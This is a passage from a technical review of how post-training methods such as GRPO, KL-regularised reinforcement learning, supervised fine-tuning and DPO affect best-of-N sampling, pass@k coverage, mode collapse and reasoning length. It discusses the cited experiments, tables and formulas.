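where the spread is the standard deviation and $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose training moves a model from mean 0 and spread 1 to mean 0.8 and spread 0.5:

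| Expected best score | N = 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.029 | 1.586 | 1.629 | 2.508 |
| After training | 0.800 | 1.315 | 1.593 | 1.615 | 2.054 |

The trained model starts higher but gains half as much from any number of extra samples, so training helps up to 11 samples and hurts from 12 onward. The curves cross where $c_N$ equals the gain in mean divided by the loss in spread, here 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

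*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) proves a more careful version. It assumes a bell curve only for the upper tail of the scores, and predicts the best of $N$ from the mean and spread of that tail, with an error that shrinks exponentially in $N$. The restriction to the tail matters because training could replace a model's worst answers with mediocre ones, which would narrow the overall spread without affecting the best of 100. A fall in the overall spread is therefore weak evidence that best-of-N has got worse.

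The formula describes what follows if the tail narrows, but not why it narrows. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would not produce the example in the table, because it multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. This favours higher scores over lower ones throughout, so the chance of exceeding any given score rises or stays the same. The best of $N$ then can't get worse for any $N$, provided the scores come from the same reward that training used. (For a pure bell curve, the mean rises by the squared spread divided by $\beta$ and the spread stays the same.) A crossover like the one at 12 samples can occur only if the model has missed the optimum or the user judges answers by something other than the training reward. The second applies in the geometry example, where the raters rewarded a familiar method and the user checks for a correct answer.

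### GRPO: right answers too rare to reinforce

A verifiable reward closes that gap because it scores exactly what the user will check. Suppose a model solves a question with probability 0.01. Drawing 256 samples finds a right answer 92% of the time. But when GRPO uses groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no right answer, since $0.99^8$ is also about 0.92. On average, the question has to come up about 13 times to produce one group with a right answer.

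Zhou builds a simple model around this gap. The base model's answers to a question are a mixture of correct ones, with total probability $w$, and incorrect ones, with probability $1-w$. The exact optimum under a KL penalty has a success probability of

$$w'=\frac{w\,e^{1/\beta}}{w\,e^{1/\beta}+1-w}$$

This is larger than $w$ for every positive $\beta$. With $w=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is 99.6%. A model that reached the optimum would do better at every $k$, so the objective cannot explain the loss of coverage that Zhou measured at 256 samples.

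Zhou blames the small groups. While a question's groups contain no right answer and so teach the model nothing, updates on other questions change the weights that all questions share and make the model more confident. If they make the rare correct approach rarer still before GRPO has reinforced it, still fewer groups will contain it. The model represents the end of this process with a threshold $\tau$. On questions where $w$ is at least $\tau$, the trained model always answers correctly, and on the others it never does. The change in pass@k on a question is then

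$$\Delta_k=\begin{cases}(1-w)^k & \text{if } w\ge\tau\\[2pt] -\left[1-(1-w)^k\right] & \text{if } w<\tau\end{cases}$$

The gain in the first line is largest at $k=1$ and shrinks as $k$ grows, while the loss in the second line starts small and grows. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, half the questions have $w=0.3$ and the other half have $w=0.01$. Pass@1 rises by 34.5 points, because the first half gains 70 points and the second half loses one. Pass@256 falls by 46 points, because the original model already solved nearly all of the first half and the trained model solves none of the second.

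The sign of $\Delta_k$ follows from the threshold, and Zhou states that GRPO need not behave this way. The drift is the weakest part of the argument. Training on a question pushes the model towards the right answer whenever there is a signal, so the damage has to come from updates on other questions, and the argument does not establish their direction. Those updates could equally make the rare approach more common, for instance if the same technique solves easier problems in the dataset.

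The effect of group size should distinguish this argument from the one about preferences. If small samples cause the loss, larger groups should reduce it. With groups of 64 instead of eight, 47% of groups would contain a right answer to this question instead of 8%. Larger groups would not help the minority answer in preference training, which loses because of the reward.

### Is the collapse in the objective?

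The best-known case against the objective itself comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse is their term for a model that ends up giving one kind of answer where several would do. They start from the same optimum as everyone else and compare two answers under it:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

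When rewards vary, the last term dominates. A reward difference of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$, the coefficient DeepSeek reported for R1, multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. An answer that the reward model scores slightly lower disappears even if it is equally correct. This agrees with the result for DPO and extends it to any graded reward.

With right-or-wrong rewards, all correct answers have the same reward, so the last term is zero and their odds relative to each other stay exactly as they were in the reference model, for any $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they use a demanding standard that calls a policy diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method with probability 0.20, by another with probability 0.01, and otherwise fails. Near the optimum for small $\beta$, these probabilities become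 0.952 and 0.048. Training has kept the base model's 20-to-1 imbalance, but it hasn't reduced coverage. The rare method is nearly five times as common as before, and the chance that 64 samples contain it has risen from 47% to 96%.

The version published in 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, states in its abstract that the objective induces diversity collapse by construction, "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". The formula supports this when rewards are graded and the penalty is weak, but when rewards are equal it supports only the narrower claim that the optimum never evens out the probabilities of the correct answers.

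One of the paper's own experiments supports this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Over a range of values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimum has the same odds between 1 and 2 in every run, whatever the value of $\beta$, so something in the training process must have made the outcomes differ.

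Their remedy does act through the objective. It adds $\beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$ to the reward of each good answer $y$, where $z$ is the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. This cancels the reference model's preference, so all good answers become equally probable at the optimum. In the example with two methods, the rarer one would need only 0.3 extra reward at $\beta=0.1$. In the number task, many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

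If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the guarantee is too weak to help with sampling, because the probability can be tiny. An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear in only about one of every 4,000 sets of 256 samples.

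*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that even if the optimum for a correctness reward is harmless, training can collapse a model onto a few correct answers, and that small samples aren't needed for this to happen. The paper computes every quantity exactly, without sampling, for a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model is restricted so that its choice of the last token can depend only on the middle one, which means it can't spread its answers over all nine correct sequences without also producing wrong ones. At $\beta=0.2$ it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. The other six correct sequences would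 have about 49% between them if the base model simply dropped its wrong answers. At $\beta=0.1$ the trained model puts 97% on just one of the three repeated-token sequences.

The restricted model collapses because it can represent always giving one correct answer more easily than giving many correct answers in the right proportions. As $\beta$ shrinks, even a small advantage in success rate outweighs closeness to the base model. Dymetman describes this as a qualitative prediction for real language models, not a theorem, and a large network is far less restricted than his toy model. But he also found collapse at small $\beta$ in an unrestricted version that could represent the optimum perfectly. Starting that version from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the path of training as well as on what the model can represent.

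A simple case shows why the route can matter. Suppose each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and the model is trained by plain gradient ascent on the success rate. Each step changes an answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The two methods above have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01, so the common method's score rises 20 times as fast as the rare one's, although both are equally correct. The common method's lead widens until the model stops making mistakes.

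Many GRPO runs have no KL penalty. Dymetman notes that without one, every model that always answers correctly has the same maximum reward, whether it uses one method or many. The path training takes therefore determines which model it produces. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents one run without the penalty, on OLMo-2-7B, as healthy. The reward climbs during that run, while the divergence from the reference model rises and then fluctuates.

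This kind of collapse removes some of the correct answers to a question, but pass@k on that question can still rise, as it would in Dymetman's toy example. Coverage falls only when the surviving method can't solve some other problem. To show that GRPO has lost coverage for this reason, an experiment would have to find problems that only the abandoned method solved, because the variety of correct answers can drop without any loss of coverage.

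### Longer chains of thought

All of these arguments treat each answer as a single independent draw. The number of tokens in the answer does not appear in the weight $F$, the exponent $1/\beta$, the share of empty groups or $c_N$.

Chen and colleagues come closest to addressing length in their work on theorem proving, where a proof is a series of steps and a program checks each one. If training leaves the model with about four equally plausible options at every step, a particular two-step proof has a probability of about 1/16 and a six-step proof about 1/4,096. Keeping more options open widens the search but makes long proofs hard to sample. The confidence that reduces coverage on short problems may therefore help on long ones. This argument concerns how many samples a long proof needs, and doesn't address whether a model would do better if it could think for longer within each sample.

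The effect of a longer chain of thought depends on how the model uses the extra tokens. A correctness reward can reinforce checking and backtracking if they lead to more right answers, which could make longer thinking more valuable even as the samples become more alike. Preference training could shorten chains of thought if raters prefer brief answers, or leave them unchanged if the score depends only on the final summary, as with R1's helpfulness reward.

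## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning

SFT can teach a model to think for longer, a possibility that the theories above leave out. This can improve test-time scaling, but SFT can also make a model's samples more alike, which weakens it. The training examples strongly influence which effect is larger.

### Teaching a model to think for longer

Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 to find the simplest training that would let a model benefit from longer thinking. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematical, and had a reasoning version of Google's Gemini write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved, which left 24,496. They drew most of the final 1,000 examples from this pool, covering 50 subject areas and favouring long chains of thought. An automatic grader judged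 only 53.6% of the Gemini answers correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the reasoning process. SFT of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, stopping by itself | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with length control | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

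GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Most of the improvement on all three sets came from SFT itself. On AIME, the original model solved 8 of the 30 problems, s1 solved 15, and forcing s1 to continue thinking added two more. Accuracy levelled off at six forced continuations, and forcing s1 to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

Some of the gain in the last row did not come from longer thinking. A cap of about 30,000 tokens raised GPQA accuracy from 56.6% to 57.6%, because it let s1 give its best guess when it was stuck in a loop. Adding "Wait" twice raised accuracy to 59.6%, which is four more correct answers. Blocking the end of thinking without adding a word lowered it to 55.1%, so extra tokens alone didn't help.

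SFT greatly extended the range of lengths the model could use. In Wu's later tests, more than 90% of the original model's answers ended within 1,024 tokens, while s1 reached its best AIME score at about 7,300 thinking tokens. The original model's answers were rarely long enough to measure how longer thinking would affect its performance.

The experiment doesn't show how much steeper the sequential curve became, because Muennighoff and colleagues never forced the original model to continue. They instead gave it up to 64 attempts and a majority vote, and it still fell short of s1. When Wu added "Wait" twice to the original model's answers, its accuracy rose by 2.3 points, so it could benefit at least a little. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the examples' length from that of their quality. Muennighoff and colleagues compared different selections of questions, all with Gemini's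 chains of thought, and they trained their follow-up model, s1.1, on those of DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length. Training a model on short solutions to the same 1,000 questions would help show whether s1 needed its examples to be long as well as good.

### Coverage over further epochs

The clearest evidence of damage comes from models that learned to state an answer with no working at all. For *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a large set of competition problems, and tested it on 500 others. They measured pass@k after each epoch, which is one full pass through the training data:

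| Llama-3-8B, answers only (%) | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| After 2 epochs | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| After 3 epochs | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| After 4 epochs | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Pass@1 rose by 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 20. A lack of room to improve can't explain this, since the later model had nearly as much left to gain and still gained far less of it. A 70-billion-parameter model did no better, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2% over the same four epochs. Chen and colleagues also checked their proposed explanation and found that the 8-billion-parameter model became steadily more confident in its most likely answers, but by the end only a small share of its highly confident answers were correct.

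Much of the coverage in the table probably comes from guessing. This is easier to see in the same model's scores on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 4,000 random guesses would include the right answer about 98% of the time. The model scored 80.5% after one epoch and 35.8% after four. The drop reflects a real loss of variety, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can still find a correct line of reasoning.

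Chen and colleagues' experiment with worked solutions is therefore more relevant to reasoning. They trained the same base model on MATH problems again, this time including the steps that led to each answer. Ordinary SFT raised pass@64 from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three. The drop to 60.9% after five was within sampling error. The gain from drawing 64 samples instead of 1 grew from 46.9 points after one epoch to 51.0 points after five.

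Smaller models trained for longer lost coverage even when they were trained on worked solutions. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Pass@1 improved throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They estimated pass@k from 100 answers per problem, using the simpler formula from the section on measurement. That formula is more likely to hide a loss of coverage than to create a false one.

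As training went on, Gemma-2-2B's samples on GSM8K also converged toward one answer and one way of solving each problem. The model gave fewer distinct answers, used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations and wrote solutions with more similar meanings.

A model can lose coverage this way without any change in its average accuracy. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.3, while another solves half the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but pass@4 is 76% for the first and 49% for the second. Dang and colleagues found that longer SFT raised average accuracy but made accuracy vary more across problems. Eventually this variation reduced coverage by more than the higher average increased it.

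### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

One remedy that Dang and colleagues tested needs no further training. They took the model after one epoch and the model after many, and averaged each weight in the two networks:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{\text{early}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{\text{late}}$$

The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original. It could reach a higher pass@1 than the late model and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, the averaged version of Gemma-2-2B scored 5 to 7% higher than the late model when a majority vote or a reward model selected the answer. Its lead grew with the number of samples, so averaging increased the gain from parallel sampling as well as the accuracy.

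Stopping early or raising the temperature worked less well than averaging the two networks. Both made accuracy more even across problems but lowered the mean, which averaging the networks avoided in these experiments. A higher temperature can therefore restore some coverage after training, as suggested earlier, but with lower mean accuracy. It is less clear why averaging two networks should preserve the strengths of both. The result also comes mainly from two small models, trained and tested on similar problems.

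A loss of variety during SFT can persist through reinforcement learning. When Dang and colleagues ran GRPO from the late checkpoint, pass@1 improved slowly. The early checkpoint did better, and the averaged model needed less data than either to reach a higher pass@1. This fits the earlier argument that GRPO can't reinforce an approach that never appears in its samples. In a companion workshop paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), Dang, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan report that pass@k failed to recover when reinforcement learning followed SFT.

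### Changing the training loss

The theory of SFT suggests another remedy, giving less weight to examples the model already solves often enough. Chen and colleagues call their version direct coverage optimization (DCO). When they trained models to give only the answer, the best model for a given number of samples was usually one trained with a loss set for about that number. Models trained for many samples did worse than models trained with ordinary SFT when allowed only a few, so a developer has to know the sampling budget before training.

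On worked solutions the benefit was smaller:

| Worked solutions (%) | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, 3 epochs | 9.0 | 41.6 | 61.7 |
| DCO for 64 samples, 3 epochs | 8.3 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| Ordinary SFT, 5 epochs | 9.9 | 40.9 | 60.9 |
| DCO for 64 samples, 5 epochs | 7.8 | 42.8 | 64.3 |

After five epochs, DCO gained 3.4 points at 64 samples and lost 2.1 points at one sample. To estimate how often the model solved each training problem, DCO had it write 64 solutions per problem, which took about ten times as much computation as the training step. Chen and colleagues then skipped problems that the model solved more than about 10% of the time. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from training on harder problems, which a developer could select with less computation.

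In theorem proving, they applied the weight separately to each step of a proof. No single setting helped much. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, success on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, ranged from 37.0% to 39.5%, compared with 37.4% for ordinary SFT. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different settings raised success to 43.6%, while the ordinary model reached 39.5% with the same total number of attempts.

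Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extended the idea from pass@N to other ways of choosing an answer. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample is right and $\tilde p$ the probability that the whole procedure returns the right answer. Their SFT loss is $-\log\tilde p$. For pass@N this gives exactly the weight $F$ from the previous section. For majority voting they count the vote as won if at least $k$ of $N$ samples are right, although the true threshold depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. In both cases, the weight on the ordinary SFT gradient is

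$$w_{\text{SFT}}=\frac{p}{\tilde p}\,\frac{d\tilde p}{dp}$$

For GRPO the weight is just $d\tilde p/dp$, because reinforcement learning maximises the success rate and not its logarithm. They multiply each answer's advantage by it. With eight votes and a threshold of four, the weights are:

| Probability that one sample is right | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in SFT | 3.97 | 3.66 | 1.72 | 0.02 |
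| Weight in GRPO | 0.0003 | 0.18 | 2.19 | 0.02 |

Both weights fall to nearly zero once the right answer is almost sure to win the vote, but they differ on hard problems. The GRPO weight is largest on questions where the vote could go either way, while the SFT weight is largest where the right answer is still far from winning. Neither weight helps when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, because the advantages stay at zero.

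Ousherovitch and Tewari tested these losses on the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using problems from MATH. The largest improvement came from SFT on final answers without worked solutions. Training for 64 samples raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%, with standard errors of about 2 points, and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. As with the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, some of the added coverage may come from guessing.

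The majority-voting experiments included worked solutions. Ordinary SFT gained little from voting, rising from 21.9% with one sample to 23.9% with 64. Each new model beat ordinary SFT by 1.0 to 2.3 points at the number of votes it was trained for, which is about one standard error at most. All three gains were positive, but their size could easily change in a test on many more problems.

In the GRPO experiments, pass@32 was 35.8% with standard training and 40.0% with training for 16 samples. The voting results are harder to explain by the theory. A model trained to win votes among 4 samples beat standard GRPO by only 0.6 points with 4 votes, but by 3.8 points with 16. A model trained for 8 votes beat it by 0.5 points with 8. If matching the loss to the budget caused these gains, they should be largest at the budget used in training. Noise may account for much of the pattern, since the standard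 errors were again close to 2 points.

Best-of-N gave a clearer crossover, though on proteins instead of reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning for best-of-N weights each answer by how its reward ranks in its batch, so the best samples count most. In one task, ProtGPT2, a language model for protein sequences, had to generate a sequence that balanced the water-repelling properties of another. Standard reinforcement learning gave an average reward of 7.26 with one sample and 8.89 for the best of 32. Training for the best of 4 gave 5.82 and 9.94. The earlier theory of the mean and upper tail predicts this crossover when training trades average quality for a better tail.

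### Repeated sampling after fine-tuning small models

A conclusion about repeated sampling could also hold after SFT even if the scores change. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a model should be if its users plan to sample it repeatedly. A common rule, named Chinchilla after the model that popularised it, is to pretrain on about 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues found that with a fixed inference budget, it was better to overtrain a smaller model, giving it far more text than the rule suggests, and use the saved compute to draw more samples.

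They fine-tuned their models for six epochs on three sets of science questions and compared the best overtrained model with the best conventionally trained one. Each model got as many samples as the same inference budget would buy:

| Pass@k at equal inference cost (%) | Overtrained, before SFT | Conventional, before SFT | Overtrained, after SFT | Conventional, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.40 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 0.38 |
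| SciQ | 1.20 | 0.22 | 66.80 | 57.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14 | 0.07 | 8.20 | 3.40 |

The overtrained model performed better in every comparison, before and after SFT. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws that still favoured overtraining after SFT, but less strongly. They connect the smaller advantage to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

These models have only 5 million to 901 million parameters, so s1 is about 35 times the size of the largest. At this budget, a model with 37 million parameters gets 27 samples and the largest gets one. Most of the scores are very low, even though the questions are simple enough for small base models. The experiment also compares different models at the same compute budget, not the slope of one model's curve before and after SFT. The advice to train small models for longer could therefore hold even if each model gained less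 from sampling after SFT.

### Which examples, and for how long

Chen and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence on how the type of example matters. They fine-tuned the same base model on either bare answers or worked solutions, with problems from the same source. Only the bare answers caused a large fall in coverage. With worked solutions, the model's confidence in its most frequent answer rose only slightly, as the theory suggested.

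Easy examples seem to hurt coverage more than hard ones do. During the first epoch of training on bare answers, Chen and colleagues calculated how one more training step on new problems of each difficulty would affect coverage at 256 samples. Early in the epoch, problems of every difficulty raised coverage. Near its end, the second-easiest level no longer raised it, and the easiest level reduced it. The model hadn't seen any of these problems before, so repetition can't be the only cause of overconfidence. A step on an easy problem may also make the model more confident on hard ones.

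The choice of examples also affected s1's accuracy, though Muennighoff and colleagues did not measure its effect on slope. When trained on 1,000 questions picked at random from the cleaned pool, the model scored 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for s1. With questions chosen only to cover many subjects, it scored 26.7%, the same as before fine-tuning. All of these examples included Gemini's chains of thought, so reasoning text from a strong model was not enough by itself to match s1's accuracy. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours instead of 7 and, as the earlier comparison showed, brought no clear improvement.

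Long chains of thought don't prevent a loss of variety. In the Olmo 3 version trained to reason at length, most of the loss of variety in meaning occurs during SFT, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The effect on coverage can still be mild. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 questions with long answers from DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on AIME. The samples became more alike, but pass@16 and pass@32 never fell. They improved more slowly from about the third epoch, while pass@1 kept rising at a steady rate.

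## Experiments on DPO and other preference training

In theory, DPO raises the odds that raters prefer one answer over another to a high power, which should make a model's samples more alike. Directly testing how this affects repeated sampling requires scores at several sample counts, before and after DPO, but few experiments include them. There is more evidence on how preference training changes the length of a chain of thought.

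### Repeated sampling

Slocum and colleagues compared DPO with their own method, Soft Preference Learning, on mathematics problems. They started with a version of Mistral-7B, an open model, already trained with SFT on chat data, and trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences about chat and reasoning. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 because it gave much better problem-solving than the 0.01 in the recipe they were following.

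The Soft Preference Learning objective has separate coefficients for variety ($\alpha$) and closeness to the reference model ($\beta$). The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole answers, while ordinary temperature acts on each token. When the ratio is 1, the method is the same as DPO.

Slocum and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems and 200 MATH problems. The measure they call best-of-N is actually pass@k, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers is correct. They grouped the MATH problems by their published difficulty level. They grouped the GSM8K problems by the number of samples another model, Mistral-Instruct-7B, needed to solve each one: up to 4 for easy, 5 to 64 for medium and more than 64 for hard. The table compares DPO with Soft Preference Learning (SPL) at a ratio of 1.1.

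| Pass@k (%) | DPO, k = 1 | SPL, k = 1 | DPO, k = 16 | SPL, k = 16 | DPO, k = 128 | SPL, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2 | 24.3 | 91.4 | 84.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0 | 5.8 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH, easy | 22.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH, medium | 5.4 | 3.4 | 36.2 | 27.6 | 69.1 | 62.0 |
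| MATH, hard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

DPO did better than Soft Preference Learning on easy and medium problems at every number of samples. On hard problems, Soft Preference Learning overtook DPO somewhere between 16 and 64 samples, and its advantage at 128 samples was large on GSM8K and small on MATH. A ratio of 1.2 raised its score on hard MATH problems to 31.9% but lowered its score on hard GSM8K problems to 43.1%, below DPO, so the best ratio depends on the problems.

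The hard GSM8K results suggest why the curves cross. If each sample from the DPO model had the average 1.43% chance of solving every problem in this group, the model would have solved about 84% of them within 128 samples. It solved only 49%, so its successes must have been concentrated on some of the problems. Soft Preference Learning had a lower average but spread its successes more evenly. Dang and colleagues saw accuracy become uneven in the same way during long SFT runs.

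Users can get part of this benefit from the DPO model without retraining it. Raising its temperature from 1 to 1.1 increased pass@128 on hard GSM8K problems from 48.8% to 54.1%, and on hard MATH problems from 28.0% to 30.6%. At 1.2, the GSM8K score fell to 21.7% as text quality declined. Min-p sampling makes higher temperatures more usable by discarding tokens far less probable than the most likely one. When Slocum and colleagues added it to both methods, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on hard MATH problems. Sampling settings therefore explain a good part of DPO's disadvantage.

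The ratios in these tests were also far from 10, the ratio that would restore the raters' own split when $\beta$ is 0.1. At a ratio of 1.1, a 4-to-1 split among raters still becomes about 300,000 to 1 at the optimum, compared with about a million to 1 under DPO. The experiment supports slightly weaker sharpening, but it doesn't show whether real training gets close to such extreme odds.

The results also don't show whether DPO reduced coverage at all, because Slocum and colleagues gave no scores on these problems for the SFT model that DPO started from. They did compare the two models on multiple-choice questions, where the DPO model's confidence predicted its accuracy less well. This fits the predicted sharpening, but choosing among four answers is very different from searching for a solution.

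Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, measured coverage before and after training, although they changed two stages at once. They put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through SFT on long reasoning and then a modified form of DPO:

| MATH500 (%) | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT and DPO | 47.0 | 67.6 | 75.8 |
| After both | 51.0 | 70.2 | 79.2 |

Drawing 32 samples instead of one added 28.8 points before training and 28.2 after. As a share of the problems missed with one sample, the gain rose slightly, from 54% to 58%. In this case, training raised scores by about the same amount at every sample count. There are no pass@8 or pass@32 scores for the model between SFT and DPO, so DPO could still have reduced coverage if SFT had increased it by a similar amount.

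### Preferring longer chains of thought

If a model writes more and scores higher after preference training, it may have moved along its old scaling curve, in which case the original model would have scored as well if it had generated as many tokens. The training may instead have changed the curve. Telling which happened requires running both models at several token limits, because one accuracy and one average length for each model aren't enough.

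Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Preference Optimization*, used DPO to encourage longer thinking in a model that had stopped improving under SFT. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 examples of long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and both its accuracy and the length of its answers had levelled off. They then reused the DeepSeek-R1 texts as preferred answers and paired them with short solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Both solutions reached the same final answer in 8,080 of about 10,000 pairs, so the pairs mostly taught length and style. (Olmo 3's DPO pairs reused text in a similar way.)

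| | Accuracy before DPO (%) | After DPO | Tokens before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 5,603 | 7,568 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 21,579 | 23,901 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.4 | 36.9 | 5,845 | 7,933 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.0 | 1,310 | 1,599 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 | 46.9 | 11,251 | 14,200 |

Yang and colleagues describe this as an 8.6% improvement in accuracy. That figure is the average of five relative changes, and the largest, 33.5%, comes from solving two more AIME problems. Average accuracy rose by about 2 points, from 55.3% to 57.4%, while the average answer became 21% longer.

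The same training worked less consistently on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 87.4% to 91.2%. On AIME it fell from 56.7% to 43.3%, a loss of four problems, although the answers grew from 11,419 to 12,875 tokens. Answers grew longer on all five test sets, but average accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

Training on pairs with a greater difference in length did not produce better results either. Yang and colleagues compared sets of 1,000 pairs, starting from another model fine-tuned on the same R1 examples. Training on pairs that differed by 621 tokens on average gave a score of 26.7% on AIME, while training on pairs that differed by 4,758 tokens gave 16.7%. On each of the other four test sets, the scores were within 2 points of each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily from two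 answers that it is about equally likely to generate.

### Fitting the length to the problem

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, wanted a reasoning model to write less on easy problems without losing accuracy on hard ones. They sampled 20 answers to each training problem and set a token budget for it:

$$L_{\text{budget}}=p\,\bar L+(1-p)\,L_{\max}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the 20 answers that are correct, $\bar L$ is the average length of the correct ones and $L_{\max}$ is the sampling limit of 4,096 tokens. If 15 of the 20 answers are correct and average 1,000 tokens, the budget is 1,774 tokens. If none are correct, it is 4,096. A correct answer scores higher the shorter it is, while a wrong answer scores higher the longer it is, up to the budget. A training pair of two correct answers therefore has the shorter one as the preferred answer, and a pair of two wrong answers usually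 has the longer one.

For training, Shen and colleagues used SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and asks for the preferred one to be ahead by a set margin. They chose it because it controls length more sensitively. They also tried SimPO with a simpler rule, always preferring the shortest correct answer to the longest correct one:

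| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Before training | DAST | Shortest preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 accuracy (%) | 94.4 | 95.8 | 89.0 |
| MATH500 tokens | 3,782 | 2,044 | 1,107 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | 73.3 | 76.7 | 36.7 |
| AIME 2024 tokens | 10,955 | 7,023 | 2,580 |
| GPQA accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 65.2 | 63.1 |
| GPQA tokens | 6,410 | 5,535 | 2,455 |

The simpler rule halved accuracy on AIME, while DAST kept it at about its original level with 36% fewer tokens. DAST also shortened answers more on the easiest MATH500 problems (by about 58%) than on the hardest (by about 41%). The 7-billion-parameter model from the same family went from 60.0% to 70.0% on AIME, a gain of three problems, with almost no change in answer length.

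An ablation on the smaller model shows how directly the pairs control the outcome:

| Pairs used for training | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.2 | 4,039 |
| Correct answers, shorter preferred | 90.0 | 1,625 |
| Wrong answers, longer preferred | 94.6 | 4,759 |
| Both kinds | 93.6 | 3,309 |

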